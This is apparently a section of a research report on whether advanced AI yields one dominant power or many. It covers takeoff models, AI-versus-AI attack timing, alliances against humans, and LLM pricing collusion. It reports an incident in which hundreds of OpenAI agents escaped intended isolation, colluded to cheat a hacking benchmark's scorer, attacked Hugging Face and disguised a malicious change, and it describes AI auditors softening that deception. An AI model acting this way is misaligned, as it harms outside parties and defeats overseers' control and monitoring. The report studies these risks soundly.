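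Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Hardly anyone has had a better head start on such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson argued that this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

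Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair comparison. A better mouse saved the engineers time but didn't make them cleverer, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement. He preferred to compare AI with the human brain, which did let humans take over the world from other animals.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on much of what makes a winner's margin large or small. Hanson listed the factors and added several that Yudkowsky suggested. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

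| Factor | Effect on the leader's margin | How it might apply to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past wins help a competitor win again | Wider | Profits from a good model pay for more chips |
| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Wider | One secret training method beats a thousand small tweaks |
| A resource is cheap to seize and defend | Wider | The first AI to take over badly protected computers keeps the others out |
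| Information leaks | Narrower | Engineers change jobs and take ideas with them |
| Competitors need each other's products | Narrower | An AI company's success also enriches its chip supplier |
| Products can suit different niches | Several may survive | One model is best at law, another at chemistry |
| There are more competitors | Smaller over second place, larger over the average | Twenty laboratories instead of three |

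Hanson thought runners-up had fared better as history went on. The form of life that all living things share seems to have eliminated every other, but farming and industry spread to many societies. He believed this was mainly because information had started to leak. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual AI revolution, with various people adding one invention to another over decades.

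They also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson pointed out that if a foom took two years and outsiders noticed after one, they would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. The Manhattan Project kept its secret from the American public for about that long, though not from Soviet spies, who helped their country catch up.

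Hanson thought a foom was possible but rather unlikely. He approved of somebody planning for it, though he worried that it would distract people from more likely futures.

### Attack, defence and a head start

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein approach the question more formally. They imagine two AIs that both seek power, one of which got started earlier. Whether both survive depends on four lengths of time:

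- Takeoff time begins when an AI comes into existence. It ends when the AI is pursuing its goals autonomously and is able to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Lag time is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- Attack time is how long the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long the second AI then needs to protect itself.

An attack is anything that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence ready. The leader attacks as soon as it can, because a rival might one day interfere with its plans.

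Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike after takeoff time plus attack time. The second AI is safe after lag time plus takeoff time plus defence time. There will be only one survivor if

takeoff + attack < lag + takeoff + defence.

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

attack < lag + defence.

Suppose the attack takes ten days, the defence takes four and the lag is a week. The defence is ready on day eleven, one day after the attack, even though it takes less than half as long. With a lag of five days, the second AI would survive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe this as a bias towards offence, because the defender has to make up for its late start.

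Because of this cancellation, whether takeoff lasts ten days or ten years makes no difference in this model if the lag stays the same. This is surprising because people often assume that a slow takeoff would leave room for many AIs. A slow takeoff would help only if it also shortened the lag or gave people time to reduce the danger in some other way.

Bostrom argued that the shape of the takeoff matters. In his example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the improving itself, and another three to reach strong superintelligence. A project six months ahead of its rival would finish three months before the rival's AI starts doing most of the improving. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model leaves this out because it assumes that an attack's success depends only on whether the defence is ready, not on how strong the two sides are. They accept that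 the shape of the takeoff would matter if relative strength affected the odds. Relative strength almost certainly would affect them, since a defence built by a roughly human-level AI might not hold for long against a superintelligence.

Nobody knows any of these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. They treat each time as a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation (SD), which measures how uncertain it is:

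| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance of a single victor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (SD 3) | 6 (SD 1) | 3 (SD 1) | Almost 100% |
| 15 (SD 3) | 30 (SD 3) | 3 (SD 1) | About 0.3% |

These numbers could be in days or weeks, as long as all three use the same unit. In the second case, the defence is ready after 18 units on average and the attack after 30, so the leader is usually far too late.

These extreme results depend on the small standard deviations. If the standard deviation of the lag in the second case were 10 instead of 3, the chance of a single victor would rise from 0.3% to about 13%. The larger value seems more realistic, since nobody can predict the gap between two future AI projects very precisely.

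A rougher method needs only a ranking of the three times. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence is longer than the attack. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, someone expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. That person puts 92% on rankings that guarantee a single victor and 8% on rankings that could go either way.

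Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think both conditions are fairly likely. They rely partly on research into cyberattacks, but *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that heavy enough investment on both sides would favour the defender.

### Why a leader might hold back

A leader that could win might still prefer not to try. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend the model to AIs that weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 60. If a failed attack would still leave the leader with 50, it should attack whenever its chance of winning is above 20%. If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, the threshold rises to 60%. Rivals would therefore be much safer if they could reliably punish a failed attack, for example by refusing to trade. Without a substantial penalty, Kirk-Giannini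 and Goldstein expect that the leader would almost always attack.

An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead should be more cautious. A follower's attack works only if the time it lags behind the leader, plus the time it needs to attack, is shorter than the time the leader needs to build a defence. The leader may also strike while the follower is still preparing, so an AI that might be the follower does better to build a defence first. Political scientists often find that rivals avoid war more easily when they know each other's strength, but that is because they can then strike a deal, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the AIs can't do.

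More rivals make an attack less attractive too. If an AI had a 90% chance of defeating each of ten rivals, and the results were independent, it would have only a 35% chance of defeating them all. It would also have to divide its resources among ten attacks. A world with many AIs may therefore be more stable than one with two, at least until some of them form an alliance or come under the same control.

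Ruling out bargains is a strong assumption. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend it by arguing that a leader could accept a concession and still attack later, when it would probably be stronger. They admit that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, as Salib and Goldstein argue about AIs and humans. They also assume that a single encounter decides the outcome, whereas real rivals would probably deal with each other for years.

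The assumption that both AIs have the same takeoff time is even less safe. If the times differ, they no longer cancel. Suppose the leader needs twelve months, and the follower starts three months later but needs only eight because it copies some of the leader's methods. The follower then finishes a month before the leader. Hanson's point about leaks is therefore very important, because a follower that learns from the leader can start later and still finish first.

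The model also leaves out people. An AI that disabled its competitors would be attacking companies backed by customers, lawyers and governments, and those governments could send soldiers to its data centres. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model fits a conflict between AIs and humans, which they expect to look more like a conventional war.

In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) uses the atomic bomb to show that a breakthrough need not bring dominance. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, four years before the Soviet Union did, but never gained control of the world. Wu observes that a rival needs only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to get than enough power to rule. The example is encouraging but limited, because the American government had many reasons not to attack a wartime ally,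 and a power-seeking AI might have none of them.

### When a lead grows

The Lag-Attack-Defence model treats the lag as a fixed number of months. What a month's lead is worth depends on how progress behaves, particularly once AI does much of the research. Suppose a follower goes through exactly the same stages as the leader, three months later:

| Pattern of progress | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
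|---|---|
| The same amount is added each month | 2 times when the follower has been going for three months, 1.25 times after a year, 1.05 times after five years |
| Ability doubles every six months | About 1.4 times throughout |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the last | 2 times with three months to go before the curve becomes infinite, 4 times with one month to go, 14 times with a week to go |

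The last pattern, hyperbolic growth, most favours a single winner. It could happen if better AI made AI research easier more quickly than the remaining problems made it harder. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might in principle produce it, but they note that physical systems normally run into limits long before any quantity becomes infinite. Growth then flattens into an S-shape and a follower that is still competing can catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happened.

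A leading project's advantage also depends on how long each round of improvement takes compared with its head start. If every round makes an AI 50% more capable and lasts three months, a project six months ahead of its rival is two rounds ahead and 2.25 times as capable. If a round lasts a week, the same project is 26 rounds ahead and almost 38,000 times as capable.

Early writing about foom often assumed very short rounds of self-improvement, because computer chips perform billions of operations a second. Today's models work much more slowly than this suggests, since every word they produce takes an enormous number of operations. Chan and colleagues say a training run can take three months or more. Rounds are shorter when developers improve an existing model, for instance through extra training or better software around it, but it isn't clear how far such improvements can go. If major progress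 continues to need long training runs, rivals a few months apart should stay fairly close.

A leader also has to turn cleverness into power before its rivals catch up. It could hack another laboratory and sabotage its training runs, perhaps too subtly for anyone to notice. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take much longer, and even a brilliant AI might not manage either in a few months.

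Even very close rivals could end up far apart if AI has a threshold like the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*. In their example of a chain reaction, a thousand neutrons almost certainly die out within 500 rounds if each produces 0.98 new ones, but grow to about 20 million if each produces 1.02.

The threshold doesn't require a sudden jump in the technology. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the gap between human and chimpanzee societies grew slowly at first and then quickly, and that it is enormous today however smoothly it grew.

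But the first company to cross the threshold may not stay alone there, because a competitor just below it can keep working and may cross a month later. Unlike chimpanzees, which weren't trying to copy humans, competing companies are trying to catch up and have venture capital to help them do it. The threshold will produce a single winner only if growth beyond it is fast compared with the time the next company needs to reach it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect growth to be that fast, though only as a best guess.

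### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure something very like the neutron number. They ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, one that continues even if nobody adds more chips or researchers. Completely automating AI research would not be enough to cause one, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than the AIs' ability to find them.

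They use elasticities, which show by what percentage one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Three of them form a loop:

1. How much does extra research effort improve algorithms? Algorithmic efficiency means how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level. It has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so the first elasticity is about 1.
2. How much does a more capable AI add to research effort? This is the one nobody has measured well.
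3. How much do better algorithms improve AI? Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI. On that scale, the third number is about 6.5.

The acceleration sustains itself if the three numbers multiply to more than 1. The unknown number must therefore be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research over 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate very roughly, from engineers' reports, that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. With that estimate, the product is about 0.6, well below the required 1.

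Reported productivity gains from AI seem to be rising. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model gave a figure of roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues find such claims hard to interpret but think the upward trend is clear, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they cite estimates ranging from 2.5 times, for one stage of training in the largest models, to 10 times for the whole process. With their other assumptions unchanged, the threshold would be about 18% using the lowest estimate and about 7% using the highest, which today's 9% would already exceed. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026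 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Chan and colleagues are somewhat more worried about what would happen after full automation. They cite research on three areas of AI that puts the returns to research effort between 1.2 and 1.9, where anything above 1 means progress speeds up. If the returns stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But experiments need chips, and some tasks may be hard to automate. They also say that productivity gains haven't reached the necessary level yet.

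An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose a training run has two equally expensive parts, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. The run then costs about half as much, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort. The leader could pull ahead for a few months, then stall on the same problem while its rivals caught up. It could also become superb at improving algorithms without becoming much better at law, medicine or war, in which case its lead might be of limited use against rivals.

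By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research and development that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This rapid rise doesn't show that Anthropic was pulling ahead of other developers. OpenAI says it uses AI in practically all parts of the company, and Google says it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. If every leading developer automates at about the same speed, they will all go faster, and the gaps between them, measured in months, may hardly change.

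A single winner in the next year or so looks unlikely on these numbers, but they are much less informative about 2030.

### What money buys and what leaks out

A company with a better model can earn more, buy more chips and train a still better model. This loop is a clear example of Hanson's cumulative advantage. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it doesn't require any change in the wider economy and is already operating inside individual AI companies.

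Investors weaken the effect because they fund most of the laboratories' spending and base their decisions on what they expect a company to become. A company in third place can keep buying chips if its backers believe in it or if it has a rich parent company. This protection could disappear quickly, because investors would stop funding the losers if they decided the race was over.

Chips will matter even more once AIs do the research. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single leading developer today has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if AI reached that level at about the present running cost. A rival with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many, even with an identical model. Its research would progress more slowly, and whoever had the most data centres would tend to pull away.

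Leaks, by contrast, help followers catch up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. A follower that learned which experiments had worked could presumably skip many of the others, so an engineer who changes jobs may save the new employer a great deal of money without copying any files.

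Falling prices are evidence that the market below the frontier is competitive. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of five to thirteen a year, partly because suppliers undercut one another. They expect today's AI abilities to become a commodity, with customers able to swap one supplier for another. Even if one company's best model were unmatched, ordinary offices and households might still use dozens of cheaper ones. But Genewein and colleagues make an exception for adversarial situations such as cyberdefence, where second-best may not be good enough.

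Public rankings have a similar weakness, because they mostly compare released models. The leading developers were close together in late 2026, and a record of how often the top place changed hands would be a reasonable measure of how open the race was. But Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their most advanced research systems internally first, and that outsiders might not notice substantial automation. A developer that appears to be a month ahead could really be six months ahead. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI, which would help reveal a growing lead as well as a dangerous acceleration.

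### Many models, few owners

The question so far has been whether one AI project would outgrow the others. The number of independent powers could also shrink while the number of good models stayed the same or rose.

A merger can increase the leader's head start over its nearest independent rival without any technical progress. Suppose ten companies are each one month behind the one ahead of it. If the first five merge, their nearest independent rival is five months behind the leader instead of one. In the terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack that takes four months could then succeed even if the rival could defend itself as soon as it caught up.

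The leader might buy its rivals because its shares would be worth far more than theirs. Bostrom's imaginary "AGI Corp" does this with government help. Competition law could prevent it, and Hanson listed antitrust among the limits on a winner. He also noted that companies can own large shares in each other, which makes losing less painful and encourages them to share information. Such deals would keep the companies' abilities close together, so the market would look healthy to someone who counted only good models, but the companies' owners would be less independent.

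A government could do the same thing faster. If the five leading companies were in one country, its government could take them all over or give them all the same orders. Their nearest rival would then be the best foreign company, so a lead of one month would become a lead of five. Ten companies in two countries could become two powers within a week if both governments did this. A government would be most tempted to do it in an emergency, such as a war or the discovery that a rival state was about to pull ahead. Employees might object and courts might delay it, but neither would be certain to stop it.

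Whoever controls something that all the developers need would have a subtler kind of power. If one firm rented computers to six AI companies, it could slow any of them down by cutting off access, even if it had never trained a model. It would be much harder for anyone to control all six if each had a different supplier.

Rivals might also give up some of their independence by agreement. Governments could set up a joint project like the one MacAskill proposes. An agreement that only limited the size of training runs would leave the companies separate. It would create a single power only if its inspectors could enforce it against everyone and nobody could leave. AIs might make agreements too, if they can solve the problem of trust that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe.

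The number of owners can also grow. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so one leading company became two. A developer that publishes a model's weights can give thousands of people independent control of copies in an afternoon, and it can't take the copies back. Those people might not be able to resist a much stronger AI, since each would have only the published model and probably few chips to run it on.

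## Would AI systems check one another or act together?

AIs with different owners may still act together. A grocer's robot and an insurer's software could cooperate against both owners, even if the owners have never met. The hope that AIs will restrain each other depends on such cooperation being rare.

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts its case studies under miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Roughly, agents miscoordinate when they want the same outcome but get in each other's way, like two ambulances blocking a junction. They conflict when they want different things and do damage over it. They collude when they cooperate at others' expense. A distributed society needs AIs that cooperate well enough to avoid accidents and wars, but not so well that they collude against people.

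### Playing AIs off against each other

Two AIs that don't want what humans want will probably also want different things from each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that such AIs would still ally against humans, but it first describes a plan to exploit their differences. Humans would put the AIs in situations where each gains by betraying the other and siding with humans. The reasoning behind the plan is that a superintelligence supervising another could conspire with it, but would have little reason to because it would have no loyalty to it.

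Evans and colleagues compare their version of this idea to the American founders' thinking. They argue that no single concentration of intelligence should regulate itself, and that power must check power. The comparison is good up to a point, but an AI that wants more power might only need to run more copies of itself, while a senator has to win over other people, who have ambitions of their own and may object.

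Many competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. Humans could make a similar offer to AIs that might conspire together. But a cartel member confesses to an authority that is stronger than the cartel and will still be there next year. An AI would have to believe that humans would give it the reward after the danger had passed, and wouldn't retrain it along with the other AIs.

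### A bargain that leaves humans out

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks a balance of power among AIs would not help humans if the AIs had different goals from ours and were willing to work together. In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argues that the outcome would then depend on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compared with humanity's. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. None of the copies would have to be smarter than a person. They could behave well while their numbers grew, just as people under an unpopular government tend to avoid hopeless uprisings but join promising ones.

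These figures show only what AIs could do if they united. Karnofsky assumes at the start that they would, and leaves the reasons for later.

Yudkowsky and Soares go further in the If Anyone Builds It supplement, claiming that coordinating AIs would leave nothing for humans unless one of them already cared about humans. The reasoning is that a bargain has to satisfy only the parties that could wreck it. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen governments, several of them bitter rivals, met in Berlin without any African rulers and agreed on rules for dividing up Africa.

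But weak parties don't always lose. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies. A simple example shows when a weak party can survive. Suppose two AIs each control 45 of the world's 100 units of resources and humans control the other 10. Any two parties can rob the third, and robbing humans destroys 5 units. If the AIs rob the humans, they have 5 units to share. If one AI and the humans rob the other AI, they have 45 units to share, minus whatever the war destroys. The AI does better by siding with the humans unless the war destroys more than 40 units.

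Humans are valuable allies in this example because they can decide which AI wins. If one AI had 60 units, the other 35 and humans 5, the stronger AI could beat everyone else combined, so human help would not change the outcome. Humans would also be vulnerable if the two AIs were equal but a war between them would ruin both, because humans would be the only party an AI could rob without ruinous losses. An alliance also depends on the AI trusting humans to keep it. A human government can promise an AI a share of the winnings, but the next government may revoke the promise.

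The exception that Yudkowsky and Soares allow could be important, because humans would need only one of the strong AIs to be aligned. An aligned AI with a tenth of the power might insist on keeping humans safe as part of its share of the deal, and people could live very well on a small part of that share.

### What a conspiracy needs

Suppose one AI keeps a company's accounts and another audits them. To cheat the shareholders together, they need a shared interest, a way to communicate, and some reason to trust each other.

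Brin's rewards for informers, if large enough, would remove the AIs' shared interest in conspiring. Communication is harder to prevent, because the auditor has to read the accounts, which could contain a signal such as an odd pattern in the last digits. Trust may be the easiest to undermine, because humans could send AIs fake invitations to conspire and punish those that accepted. If an AI would gain 10 from a real plot and lose 100 if caught, it should refuse every invitation once it thought more than about 9% of them were fake.

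Large conspiracies should also be fragile. If each of 700 members independently had a 1% chance of informing, the chance that nobody informed would be less than 0.1%.

But copies of one model don't decide independently. If the first copy wouldn't inform, the other 699 probably wouldn't either, at least in the same situation. Adding copies to a conspiracy could therefore add little risk of exposure. The fake invitations could also stop working on every copy if the model learned to recognise them.

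### Collusion without a word

Experiments on pricing show how little communication AIs need to act together. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that the competitor was also a computer. The agents could influence each other only through their prices.

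Each product cost 1 to make. Two sellers who thought only about the current round would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The researchers' demand formula gives these approximate profits per round:

| Prices | One seller's profit | The other's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| One undercuts at 1.65 | 41 | 20 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |

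A seller that undercuts its rival gains about 7 for one round. If the rival then cuts its price too and both end up at 1.47, each earns about 12 less per round than before. A seller that expects retaliation therefore does better to keep its price high, even though the sellers have made no agreement.

The agents, which ran on GPT-4, consistently charged more than the competitive price. Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. One repeated that profit came first, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The first version led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's, but the average price under the second was still 1.69, above the competitive price.

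The agents' notes suggest that they did this to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern affected prices, the researchers returned to early points in finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. Agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

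These habits persisted in a better model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

"Collusion" is a loose word for this, since the agents made no agreement and perhaps broke no law. They served their owners faithfully, and only the customers, who had no AI in the market, lost. The result weakens the hope that rivalry alone will protect outsiders. A merchant could use such an agent in good faith and never know what it was doing. ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

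Collusion could also extend beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products tended to divide the market among themselves instead of competing on every product. This is closer to the bargain that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, though on a much smaller scale.

### Mixing the models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), from a researcher at Pusan National University, tests whether sellers in one market find it harder to keep prices high when they run on different models than when they run on copies of the same model, such as GPT-4. Using different models did not by itself reduce collusion. How readily an agent colluded depended on its model. A model inclined to hold prices high could lead while another followed, without being assigned these roles. The profits could go to a different firm from the one that raised the price.

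*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports something similar for models of different sizes: the larger one sets a high price and the smaller one follows. But it also finds that collusion can be easy to break. Two patient agents, which took future profits into account, priced 22% above the competitive level when they ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 57% above it on a recent closed model. When patient agents were asked to avoid collusion, without being told how, prices fell to 29% below the competitive level.

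Short-sighted agents also charged much less. Fish and colleagues had earlier told GPT-4 that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. The results may differ because a mild preference for early profits is weaker than ignoring the future, or because the studies used different models. Regulators would be unwise to rely on a particular wording without testing it on the model in question.

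A plain instruction can work, which is encouraging, but the agent's owner has to want it to compete. A shop owner has no obvious reason to give that instruction, because the shop makes more money without it. An AI that was colluding against its owner for reasons of its own might also ignore the instruction.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents cooperated on a much larger scale to attack a real company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

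OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, though the agents weren't told this. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of those with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for other agents in a shared system.

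| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, late evening | One agent posts a request for help |
| Three hours later | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July | A new agent starts assigning work to others |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents switch to attacking Hugging Face |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at once for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

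By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. They spent most of their effort trying to find a general way to cheat on the test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the test was scored. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were already established on the message board and still active took part. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

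The agents divided the work rather like a large organisation. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and other agents passed its work further down. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator. Some agents with little time left risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that could help only other agents. Recruiters looked for such volunteers and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

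METR thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. Genewein and colleagues list large groups of cooperating agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence.

The agents also developed rules that let an agent declare a "hold" on shared work, claim ownership of a resource, or veto a plan. In one case, a team's shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. A teammate with a backup looked up what others had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file only when nobody objected. The owner later thanked the teammate.

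These rules protected the agents' project but not people outside it. One agent that had gained access to an outside computing service reasoned that it was free to explore because nobody on the board had declared a hold. Many of these agents respected roles and rules, as supporters of institutional alignment want AIs to do, but the agents had written the rules themselves.

At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The optimists are counting on agents like this, but its refusal did not stop the attack. A lone dissenter can protect outsiders only if it can report to someone who is ready to act.

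The agents also miscoordinated a fair amount. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work during a hold. A third accidentally impersonated a colleague and set off an action it hadn't intended. After that, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures, which let a reader verify who sent a message. They sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

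Humans can probably take little comfort from these muddles, because the agents had started without a common language for their messages, a list of members or any agreed procedures, and they invented all three within days.

One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. The incident suggests that developers can't safely assume agents are separate just because somebody designed them to be.

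### Copies and rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one OpenAI research model that the company hadn't intended to release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. This was closer to a million copies of one company's AI than to a society of different AIs, and it gave the agents several advantages that a group of rival AIs would lack.

The agents' interests hardly conflicted. One agent's success on the test didn't hurt the others, so a trick that worked for everyone was worth sharing. METR also noticed agents understanding messages from each other that seemed far too short for an outsider to follow, perhaps because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they took orders from strangers so readily.

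The incident therefore counts heavily against the idea that copies of one model will police each other. It is much weaker evidence about AIs from different developers whose owners compete. A fairer test would use agents built on different models, give them opposing goals, and offer a reward for reporting a plot to humans. If most of them still joined the plot, that would seriously undermine the hope that AIs will check one another.

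Still, copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined the attack. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents. AIs can share an interest because of their situation, even if their goals differ. Any agent with an impossible task had a reason to want a weaker scorer, whatever model it ran on. Similarly, every AI that has to pass an audit might prefer a careless auditor. Companies that compete for customers often lobby together against a regulation, and AIs might cooperate against an auditor even if that were their only shared interest.

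Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, has the advantage that many different people run agents there. But the agents mostly talk, and what they say is weak evidence of what they would do with something to gain or lose. Humans also influenced some of the posts, so an owner may have prompted an agent's call for an uprising. The agents in the July attack, by contrast, had a definite goal and four days to pursue it, and METR could trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. Researchers would learn more about rivalry by watching Moltbook's agents trade or compete for a limited resource than by reading their posts.

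### The same mistake many times over

AIs can fail to check each other even when they aren't conspiring. Suppose three AI auditors each miss 10% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, only one fraud in a thousand will get past all three. If they are copies with identical blind spots, one in ten will, because the second and third auditors catch nothing that the first missed.

Partial overlap is nearly as bad. If half of each auditor's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 5% of frauds will get past all three, fifty times as many as with independent auditors. Hiring a hundred more with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the shared 5% would remain.

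The July attack was partly a correlated failure. The agents had worked out the secret codes within hours, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the codes, so they didn't think they could use them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and an agent could have got a perfect score by handing in its code. Instead, hundreds of agents went to enormous trouble to get around the check. They had plenty of opportunity to correct each other, but they were all reasoning from the same document in much the same way.

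METR's own investigation is a small example of AIs checking AIs. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project as a harmless one, and the analyst didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the board had approved it.

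The researchers saw no specific evidence that either analyst had meant to mislead them, but they add that they might not have noticed if one had. OpenAI also defined the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, so METR may not have been able to report everything relevant to the incident.

AI checkers are still useful. Without them, the investigators couldn't have covered so much material in six days, and people caught a number of the analysts' errors. But a second opinion from the same model is much less useful than one from a model with different training, and both are less useful than one from a person who has time to read the evidence. Switching to another developer's model removes only some of the blind spots, because developers train on much the same text.

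Competing firms can create the same problem by accident. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI runs a store where people share ready-made versions of ChatGPT, including some for pricing. If one of these became popular, rival sellers could end up using the same model with the same instructions. Each seller would have its own AI, but the AIs would probably all react to a shortage or a rumour in the same way at the same time.

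### When AIs fall out

Making AIs less willing to cooperate also has dangers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AIs could fight disastrous wars even if each did exactly what its developers wanted. Its example is the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded a nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, yet they nearly started one because they had trouble reaching a bargain.

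Some measures that stop AIs from plotting together could also stop them from defusing a crisis. Two AIs that run rival countries' air defences might need a private channel to clear up a false alarm within seconds. They couldn't do this if their owners had banned all communication between them, and if the owners had filled the channel with fake messages to test the AIs' loyalty, neither AI could safely believe the other's explanation. Customers benefit when distrust between two sellers leads to a price war, but distrust between these AIs could lead to an armed conflict that would benefit nobody living under the air defences. The owners would need to let the two AIs talk about false alarms while keeping a record that people, and preferably a differently trained AI, could inspect.

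## Comparing the risks of the two futures

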